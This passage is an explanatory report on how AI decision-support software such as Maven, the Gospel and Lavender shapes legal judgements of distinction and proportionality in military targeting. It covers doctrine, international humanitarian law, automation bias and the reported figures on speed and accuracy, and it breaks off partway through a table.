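# How AI decision-support interfaces affect distinction and proportionality judgements in military targeting

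## How a strike is approved and what the law requires

Military targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack and by what means. Staffs long did this work with photographs, maps and typed lists. Many now also use software, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), that picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks possible targets, estimates how many civilians a strike may kill or drafts the file submitted for approval. A person still approves the strike. Under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, that person and the people who plan the attack must judge whether the target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and what they can do to reduce it.

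The people who approve a strike judge distinction and proportionality largely from what a screen shows them. Its labels, scores, images and queues may influence those judgements, for better or worse. The evidence on how much they do so is uneven, and consists of some experiments, a few investigations of real strikes, and a good deal of legal and psychological argument. Where a screen could make a difference depends on who decides what, and when.

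### One target, from nomination to strike

In an invented case, an army is fighting an armed group around a mid-sized town. An analyst who has watched a week of drone video notices that vans from a known rocket-launching area keep stopping at a tyre workshop on the edge of town. Two intercepted calls mention "the tyres" on days when the group fired rockets. She opens a file on the workshop and nominates it as a target because she thinks the group stores rockets there. She is an operator, a term for anyone who works the targeting system or prepares a target in it.

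Other operators fill in the file. One checks the building against the list of protected sites, and another determines its coordinates. An intelligence agency gives a second opinion that the building is probably used for storage, but that the owner also repairs ordinary cars. A weapons specialist proposes a bomb and estimates that a strike at night might kill two or three people in the neighbouring houses, and that a strike by day might kill more because customers would be around.

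The legal adviser, a military lawyer on the commander's staff, then reads the file. He wants to know what the callers actually said, who else visits the workshop and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. He advises that the strike would be lawful at night with the smaller bomb, provided the evidence of storage still holds. Approval is up to the commander, who reads a short summary, hears the lawyer, asks how many rockets the group would lose, and approves the strike for two in the morning.

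An hour before the strike, a drone operator sees a family carry bedding into the workshop. He reports it and the commander suspends the attack. Two days later the family has gone, the staff checks the file again, and an aircraft drops the bomb.

The commander in this example did not watch the week of video herself. She relied on a one-page summary of a folder that itself summarized the video and the calls. People prepared summaries for commanders long before AI, so a fair comparison would measure the software against that older chain of summaries rather than against a commander who sees everything.

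### The six phases and where the legal judgements fall

US and NATO forces organise this work as the joint targeting cycle, a procedure of six phases. The fullest public description is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for targeting by forces from more than one service. The NATO version follows much the same logic. US staff officers still learn the cycle. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the six phases in ten training days, with a one-hour lesson on the law of war and another on collateral damage estimation, the forecasting of harm to civilians and civilian objects. In practice, staffs run several phases at once and return to earlier ones when the facts change.

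In phase 1 (commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent), the commander of the joint force sets out what the operation is for and which kinds of target matter most. Nobody has named a specific target yet, but the guidance sets the criteria for identifying one and specifies who at lower levels may validate it, so it shapes every later judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient. Military advantage is also judged against the commander's objectives. For example, destroying rockets is worth more to a commander whose objective is to stop rocket fire than to one who wants to hold a bridge forty kilometres away.

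In phase 2 (target development and prioritisation), analysts study how the parts of the enemy's forces depend on each other, identify the important ones and open an electronic target folder on each candidate. The folder is a set of web pages that hold intelligence, planning and legal information about the candidate. If the commander thinks a candidate is easy to mischaracterise, or that it may serve both civilians and fighters, the staff can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, but this is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. They add that the agencies' response clarifies the risk and does not restrict the commander's authority to engage.

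The next step is validation, in which a board or similar body checks that the candidate fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may open or continue fire. Distinction, meaning whether the candidate is a lawful target at all, is mostly judged at this stage. Candidates that pass go on a target list, sometimes with restrictions, and the staff then ranks the nominated ones by priority.

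Militaries keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, alongside their target lists. An entry on the no-strike list is not necessarily a legal finding, because some places are listed for policy reasons. Germany entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that not every attack on a listed entity breaks the law. In practice, it matters more that a building's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target.

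In phase 3 (capabilities analysis), specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate its effects, including collateral damage. The choice of weapon is a legal judgement as well as a technical one, because the law requires attackers to choose means that reduce civilian harm.

The commander judges proportionality in phase 4 (commander's decision and force assignment). Because full target folders are too long for the planners, targeting staff condense them into summary files and worksheets that cover the case for the target, the weapons analysis, the collateral damage estimate and the likelihood that the weapon will reach the target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the collateral damage estimate, considered alongside the weapons analysis, informs how the commander applies proportionality. The commander formally approves, rejects or amends a draft list of targets in order of priority.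 In a large campaign, one approval may therefore cover many targets, and the attention each target gets will depend on how the staff lay out the briefing. If the expected collateral damage exceeds the criteria set for the theatre, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Units plan and carry out the strike in phase 5 (mission planning and force execution). They must check that the target is still at the location in the file and still matches its description. Part of this check is what doctrine calls positive identification, which means identifying the target from observed characteristics, using anything from visual recognition to electronic signals. Italy recorded a differing view in NATO's doctrine, that positive identification belongs in phase 5 only for dynamic targets. Whatever the check is called, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be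 unlawful applies in this phase, as it did when the family moved in.

Phase 6 (combat assessment) covers what the weapon hit, how well it worked, what civilian damage it did, and whether to strike again. A second strike is a new attack, so every judgement must be made again. A commander who learns in this phase that the staff's estimates of civilian damage have been too low will also find it harder to claim that relying on the next estimate is reasonable.

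The legal adviser works across the phases. In US doctrine, the lawyer advises the commander and staff on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and reviews the selection of targets and the assignment of forces.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The workshop was a deliberate target. Staff knew of it, had prepared it as a target in advance and had planned an action against it, either at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which staff either did not expect to find or knew about but had not chosen for the current cycle. It usually takes place within the current 24-hour period of operations. Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing, not in the kind of target.

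Suppose the drone crew sees a van leave the workshop with long tubes in the back. The crew and the operations centre then go through six steps. They detect the van (find), locate and positively identify it (fix), and keep it in view (track). Next they validate it against the guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain a decision (target). The force then strikes (engage) and takes a first look at the result (assess). The crew and the operations centre thus carry out a shortened version of phases 2 to 4 in a few steps within phase 5.

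The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the same general standards of diligence apply to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but that staff might not characterise a dynamic target in the same detail before the strike. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. This rule is sensible, but it leaves someone under time pressure to judge how much intelligence is enough. If a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the crew may find and identify the target almost at once, and the approval that follows can be much shorter. Commanders can prepare for this by stating in advance how much risk they accept. The doctrine allows them to accept more risk to civilians in a major campaign when the target is, for example, a weapon of mass destruction.

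Deliberate and dynamic targeting also overlap. An on-call target is planned through the deliberate process but struck through the dynamic one, so its file may be weeks old when somebody acts on it.

Time pressure does not change the legal tests. A commander with four minutes to decide must still distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, and take feasible precautions. But the commander can find out less in that time, so the judgement relies more on the information already on the screen.

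### The rules and their wording

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949, a 1977 treaty to protect victims of international armed conflicts.

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, under Article 51(3). Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. They must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action", and their destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tyre workshop is not a military objective by nature, but it becomes one by use if the group keeps rockets in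 it. If the group moved the rockets out last week, that use has ended and a strike would probably offer no definite advantage, even if the target file was accurate when an analyst wrote it.

States interpret the test differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count contributions to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as well as to its war-fighting, though they concede that the treaty definition does not contain the phrase. Their reading can include economic assets that pay for a war. Few other states have adopted it, so two allied officers looking at the same screen could disagree about the law.

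Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is presumed not to be in military use if there is doubt. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. There is some doubt about nearly every target, so a literal reading would rule out most attacks, and states have tried to limit the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understood the rule on persons to apply only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

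The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the judgement has to be assessed on what people expected before the strike. The actual death toll is evidence about that judgement but does not settle whether it was lawful.

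Article 57, on precautions, is the longest of these provisions and the one closest to daily staff work:

- In all military operations, those who conduct them must take constant care to spare civilians (57(1)).
- Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (57(2)(a)(i)).
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm (57(2)(a)(ii)), and must refrain from launching an attack expected to be disproportionate (57(2)(a)(iii)).
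- They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive (57(2)(b)).
- They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit (57(2)(c)).
- Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least (57(3)).

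"Feasible" is usually read to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Better tools can therefore increase what the law requires. If a staff can check in thirty seconds whether people are sleeping next door to a target, it is hard to argue that checking was not feasible.

It also matters that precautions come before the proportionality judgement. The number of civilians a strike is likely to kill depends on the bomb and the hour, which the staff chooses as precautions. Until the staff has chosen them, the commander has no settled forecast to weigh. A commander who starts by asking whether five expected deaths would be excessive has not considered whether a different bomb or hour could reduce that number.

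### Who is bound

According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. Several states with large or active armed forces have not ratified it. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign it.

Those states are still bound by custom, the unwritten law that arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of customary humanitarian law by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck, who concluded that distinction, proportionality and the main precautions bind all parties to a conflict, both in wars between states and in civil wars. The conclusion about civil wars matters for the tyre workshop, because the Protocol normally does not cover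 a fight between an army and an armed group, even when the state has ratified it. The United States has disputed the study's methods and some of its findings, but accepts the core principles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list distinction and proportionality among the fundamental principles that apply to all targeting decisions.

Customary law is least settled on how to treat people who may or may not be civilians. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found little state practice on this question in civil wars, and the United States long rejected the Protocol's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the US Department of Defense argued that customary law contains no such presumption, and that no rule stops a commander from acting on the available information in a doubtful case. The department worried that a presumption would demand more certainty than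 war allows and would reward an enemy who hides among civilians. Critics replied that this position left an attacker free to act on a hunch.

In July 2023, the Department revised the passage to require decision-makers to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is much closer to the Protocol but does not match it. Under the Protocol, the presumption of protection applies in case of doubt, whereas the revised manual starts from that presumption and allows information to remove it, without stating that remaining doubt restores it. The two rules will often lead to the same result, but they could differ when the evidence points to military use and serious doubt remains. That difference is awkward if software is to express doubt as a number.

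### The reasonable commander, and why "excessive" has no number

Lawyers assess a commander's judgement by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in those circumstances, on the information reasonably available at the time. The legal scholars Ian Henderson and Kate Reece have called this standard objective but qualified. It is objective because an honest but foolish commander can fail it. The standard is qualified in that the reasonable commander is imagined in the real one's position, with the same time pressure and incomplete information, and with a commander's training and experience. In its commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC accepts that this leaves a fairly broad margin of judgement and calls for common sense and good faith in using it.

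International courts have applied similar standards. In the 2003 *Galić* case, on the siege of Sarajevo, a trial chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Because the test requires reasonable use of information, a commander cannot plead ignorance of something a single question would have revealed, or of an unread warning in the file. Whether relying on a given piece of software counts as reasonable use is contested.

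Proportionality depends on the civilian harm and military gain expected before a strike. A strike that kills twenty people may therefore have been lawful if nobody could reasonably have foreseen their deaths. A commander who expected many civilian deaths for little military gain may have acted unlawfully even if nobody was killed.

The treaty attaches no figure to "excessive", partly because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage can also change while the expected civilian harm does not. Destroying the rockets in the workshop helps an attacker more just before an offensive than after a ceasefire, even if the number of people next door stays the same. Two expected deaths might be excessive for a nearly empty shed, while ten might not be for the headquarters that directs the rocket fire. In 2000, the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia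 for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm, and that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases either.

Because the standard is open-ended, outsiders can seldom prove a breach except in gross cases. The Statute of the International Criminal Court makes prosecution even harder by requiring that the harm be "clearly" excessive. A fixed limit on deaths would be easier to apply and check, but it would take no account of what the strike is for. Armed forces do use numbers as policy, for instance to decide how senior the approving officer must be. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the decision to authorise or refer a strike does not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", nor from casualty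 estimates alone.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives information or recommendations to a person who decides. Such systems have been in use since the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees that experts built by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Developers now use machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that someone wrote down. This makes the system more capable but also harder to question.

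In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide what these systems do into description, prediction and recommendation. Flagging vans in a video is description, forecasting where the vans will be tomorrow is prediction, and putting the workshop on a list of proposed targets is recommendation. One system may do all three. Wood and colleagues also distinguish processing intelligence from nominating targets, and argue that criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. Their argument has merit, because an error in a translation tool and an error in a target list reach the commander by different routes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

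Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, someone must believe it and act on it before anyone is hurt. They also note that autonomous weapons are used to carry out a mission, whereas decision-support systems can be used at nearly every stage of the targeting cycle, from nominating targets to assessing damage.

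The line between them can depend on a setting. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages it without the operator. The line can also depend on how operators behave. An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally deciding, but may be exercising little judgement. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that such systems are benign because they only assist. They argue that software that helps identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their case study relies on reported uses by Israel's armed forces, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of how often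 it materialises. Even a system that only ranks targets affects which files a person opens, and therefore which targets receive any human judgement.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

Whether human review is a real safeguard depends on how people treat advice from machines. Psychologists have named several errors people make with such advice.

Automation bias is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it. An operator makes an error of commission if she accepts the label "rocket store" for a workshop where the video shows only tyres. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the clinic behind the workshop because it isn't marked on the map. Errors of omission are harder to catch afterwards because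 they leave no bad recommendation in the record.

The definition depends on the system's accuracy. Someone who agrees with a system 95 times out of 100 may be biased, or the system may simply be good. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often the system is right, and in targeting the truth about a building or a person may never be established. A high approval rate is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not show by itself whether the person is biased.

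Algorithm aversion is the reverse error, in which people reject a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants, or more than they would reject the same advice from a person. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it forecast better than the human alternative. A commander shows it if she dismisses a correct warning that the neighbouring houses are occupied because the software miscounted last week, when she would have forgiven an analyst the same mistake. Civilians can die from this error too, and telling people to distrust the machine could make it more common.

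Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or opinion to keep a later judgement too close to it. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, subjects watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the 10 and 45 among those who had seen the 65. In targeting, the file on the workshop might open with an estimate of two civilian deaths. If a later report places four families in the houses around it, the commander might raise the estimate only to three. An analyst's handwritten figure can have the same effect, but software can put a number at the top of every file before anyone has formed a view.

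## What targeting systems show their users

The analyst in the tyre-workshop case had to check drone video in one system, intercepted calls in another and the list of protected sites in a third. Newer targeting software puts such material on one screen and adds its own marks. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which every US combatant command now has. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it to a friendly audience at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* includes a transcript. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what Maven produced in that year's war with Iran, so outsiders know the system mainly as its owners present it.

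### From a dot on the map to a fire order

Maven's main display is a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the project, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as a kind of Google Earth for war. White dots on the map show a location's elevation and coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe. The map draws on drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and users can switch layers of data on and off. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

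Showing intelligence from different sources on one map can help with distinction. An analyst is more likely to notice that intercepted calls and video conflict if both appear at the same spot. But a dot based on a database entry that nobody has updated for years may look as reliable as one based on current intelligence. Out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Users may also see different maps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that Maven restricts data and adapts the interface to the user's role and clearance. This makes it easier to share a picture with allies, but a commander might approve a strike without seeing an item that was on the analyst's screen.

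The next layer shows detections from computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures. The models search live video and put a yellow box around whatever they find, and analysts are supposed to confirm or correct the label. Small choices in how these marks are drawn affect what a person can check. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recalls that early versions judged every video frame separately, so the marks flickered on and off and analysts soon stopped using them. The developers also had to choose between a box and a coloured blob. A blob could cover an object on someone's shoulder that might be a weapon.

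Labels can also be too coarse. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, which supplied some of the early models, at one point dropped finer categories and used only "people" and "vehicles". Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon from a grocery basket, sometimes from as few as three pixels, but a box marked "person" does not help them do that. Manson adds that the models have since improved.

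Stanley turned a detection into a possible target with three mouse clicks. The detection then became an entry on a board whose columns represent different kinds of decision. Flecto's summary of the video lists the columns as deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. Stanley did not mention the no-strike check or the validation that come before an object goes on a target list. These may take place inside the columns or in another system, and the army exercises that Probasco studied did include filtering candidates down to lawful, valid targets. Still, an entry made with three clicks can look much like one that a staff spent a week on.

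Maven then proposes how to strike by ranking the available aircraft, artillery and other units. According to CSIS, the comparison in the Pentagon's demonstrations uses time to strike, distance and fuel. Flecto's summary also lists how well the weapon suits the target and how much ammunition is left, and shows a top match that could hit the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. None of these criteria measures harm to civilians. The map can show where civilians are, so an operator could take them into account, and the criteria are adjustable, so a military could add expected civilian casualties. Without that addition, the top-ranked unit is the fastest or most convenient one, which may not be the one that would do the least harm to civilians nearby.

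The last step is a person's approval, after which Maven automatically sends the target information and the fire order to the artillery unit, according to the CSET paper *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), Palantir representatives describe trials in which a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. They also give an example in which the system sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot had only to release the missile. Automatic transfer prevents errors in retyping coordinates, but it also removes a person who might have questioned coordinates that pointed at a clinic.

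Manson's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) gives a rough count of how much human work Maven replaces. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that did most to develop Maven, had people at six points in its process: assessing the approach, assessing the data, deciding to act, communicating the decision, firing and reporting the result. Maven left the decision and the firing to people, put them in a supervisory role over the data, and took over the other three. The count dates from 2023 and 2024 and is little evidence of how carefully anyone decides. One officer told Manson that he went along with the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept.", a remark Kraus quotes in a review of her book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). We can't tell whether he was too trusting without knowing how often those conclusions were right.

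### What a language model adds

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do a different job from the models that draw boxes. They speed up the work around targets rather than finding them in imagery, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can sift through large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Analysts can ask it questions in plain English and upload their own documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the project, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

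A written summary generated by a model is harder to check than a yellow box drawn on an image. An analyst who doubts the box can look at the pixels inside it. If she doubts a sentence such as "the workshop has served as a rocket store since May", she has to find out which reports it rests on, whether they were independent, and whether the model left out a report that mentioned the owner's ordinary customers. Maven's supporters say that the system tags its data, so a reader can trace a claim to its source more easily than in a folder of slides, which is a real advantage for those who have time to do it.

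The sources may also be AI-generated. Manson reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces many of Maven's detections, already issues some AI-generated intelligence reports that no human has written or checked. If an analyst files such a report and a model later summarises the file, a commander could count the same evidence twice.

More is publicly known about how much the military uses language models than about what it uses them for. At one point in the Iran war, daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. That figure doesn't show whether staff were drafting target summaries, planning fuel deliveries or writing software. The model behind the interface may also change. Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language functions, but the Pentagon fell out with the company in 2026 and President Trump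 ordered agencies to stop using its technology within six months. CSIS could not say which models would replace Claude. Results from testing how well one model summarises a target file might not apply to its successor, even if the interface looked the same.

### Fewer people, more targets

The most quoted claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do what took 2,000 in 2003. It comes from Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000 staff. The 2003 cell was working in a war, while the Corps was taking part in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that runs from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Sources also date the result differently, with CSIS placing it in the exercises of 2023–2024 and Mikolic-Torreira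 and Probasco placing it in 2022. The comparison is decent evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show whether the smaller cell caught as many mistakes, or how many of the roughly 1,980 additional staff in 2003 had been catching them.

Probasco also reports that army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Newspapers sometimes mistake this goal for a result. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per decision if each decision needed only one person. Few of the questions the legal adviser asked about the workshop could be answered in that time unless someone had prepared the answers.

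US Central Command announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These counts of targets struck do not show how many of the targets software had found, or how many decisions people made on the day. Manson told Democracy Now! that the first day's figure was "not exclusively down to AI". Some of the preparation must have come earlier, because Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has said that one person did the planning for some 2,000 targets in two weeks.

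The comparisons with earlier wars are less reliable. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* describes the day as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. These comparisons can hardly both be right if they measure the same thing. Sankar's baseline for 2003 is 50 to 100 planners working for six months on about 1,000 targets. That is far fewer than 2,000 staff, presumably because he had a different team in mind.

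An unnamed official told Manson that the United States had gone from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and could reach 5,000 with language models. The 5,000 figure is a claim about capacity, and the average in Iran was less than a tenth of that. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. These figures leave little doubt that the work has become much faster, but they come almost entirely from people who run, sell or use the system, and none of them measures the quality of a legal judgement.

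### How often the detections are right

Articles about Maven often say that it is 60 per cent accurate. The figure appears to come from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article, which reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The same article described a separate trial at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in 2020, which did not produce the 60 per cent figure. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts that software in this trial picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Writers who repeat the 60 per cent figure usually give no test date, number of images or type of object. The test can be dated only to before March 2024, so the figure is at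 least two and a half years old.

It is also unclear what "correctly" covers. A model could miss four tanks in ten, or it could label four school buses in ten as tanks, which would endanger the civilians on board.

Other figures vary with place and date. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the first algorithm reached about 80 per cent a week after its combat trials began, but Kraus reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, mentions models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, long after its introduction there, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a map of a 20-square-kilometre town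 would have 200 false marks. Analysts may reject most of them, but checking them takes time.

However, the same review describes a case in which Maven detected a person faster than an analyst did. Just before a drone strike, the analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than one second. Software that is mediocre at naming objects may still be very good at detecting that someone is present, which can be enough to save a life before a strike.

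Newer official statements are mostly about speed. Whitworth told an audience in 2025 that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent (Defense One, 2025), but this figure does not measure accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for the detections. Neither the agency nor the Pentagon appears to have published a dated test result for the models used in Iran, so the old 60 per cent figure should not be used to describe the present system, though no better figure has replaced it.

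### The Gospel and Lavender

Of Israel's two best-known systems, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to an operator, while Lavender reportedly marks people. In November 2023 the Israeli army described the Gospel as software that gives an intelligence researcher a recommendation, and said the aim was for the recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely. This is a questionable aim, because the match would also improve if researchers stopped disagreeing with the software. The former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine had produced 100 in one day in 2021. His figures are for targets produced, unlike Central Command's figures for Iran, which are for targets struck.

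Most of what outsiders know about the two systems in the Gaza war began with the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. In November 2023 he reported that the army's target files stated how many civilians an attack was likely to kill. In April 2024 he published an account of Lavender from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that it rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked some 37,000 people. A commander who wanted more targets could get them by lowering the cut-off rating, without any change on the ground. A separate tool alerted officers when a marked person had gone home.

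One of the officers' two famous claims is that approving a target took about 20 seconds. One officer said he spent that long on each target, dozens of times a day, and felt that he added nothing but a stamp of approval. According to the report, the check often consisted of making sure that the target was a man. The 20-second figure is his estimate of his own pace during a period when the army was going after large numbers of junior fighters. That pace may well have been typical of his unit, but no published log shows how typical it was of the army.

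The other claim concerns Lavender's accuracy. Officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time on whether a person belonged to Hamas. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. However, the check depended on the intelligence the checkers had, and it counted people marked, not people attacked. The 90 per cent figure is also not comparable with Maven's 60 per cent, which concerns objects in pictures.

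The army denied the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and contains no list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. *The Guardian* published the officers' accounts on the same day as Abraham, but its report does not independently confirm his, because he had shared the testimony with the newspaper.

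Later reporting disputes parts of both versions. In December 2024 Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post* described a fuller procedure for the Gospel than a rubber stamp, in which an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. She also reported disagreement inside the army about the quality of the intelligence that AI produced. In April 2025 Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer of *The New York Times* wrote that Lavender had learned from a database of confirmed Hamas members to predict who else belonged, and that Israel had used it early in the war to help choose targets although its predictions were imperfect. Their report supports Abraham's description of the software and is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, but it neither confirms nor refutes the 20-second figure. The existence of a predictive score is now fairly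 well supported, but how carefully officers usually reviewed it remains in dispute.

### Elements that the systems share

Other armed forces are building or buying similar tools. Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground on a shared map. In 2022 the United States sent Ukraine locations that Maven had found, up to 267 in one day. It called them "points of interest" because "target" might have suggested that the United States was a party to the war. The British Army tested a targeting network called Asgard in Estonia in 2025, and NATO bought its own version of Maven that spring, according to Kraus. European armies differ in how far they let software connect the sensor to the weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead told Rozouvan that the company's system can adapt to how much targeting a military wants to automate, within the law and with a person still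 involved.

Most of these systems' screens combine some of the same seven elements. Each element bears on a particular legal judgement but leaves the user with more to find out.

| Element | Example | Legal judgement it feeds | What the user still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Vehicle" beside a yellow box | Distinction | Whether the vehicle is military or in military use |
| Score | Lavender's reported rating from 1 to 100 | Distinction, and how much doubt remains | How often people with that rating really are fighters |
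| Image | Drone video or a satellite picture | Distinction, verification, and the duty to cancel or suspend | How old the image is and what lies outside the frame |
| Casualty number | Expected civilian deaths in a target file | Proportionality, and the choice of weapon and hour | How the staff arrived at it and how far off it could be |
| Ranking | Strike units in order of time to target | Choice of means; for a ranked list of targets, also military advantage and the choice between targets | Whether expected civilian harm affects the order |
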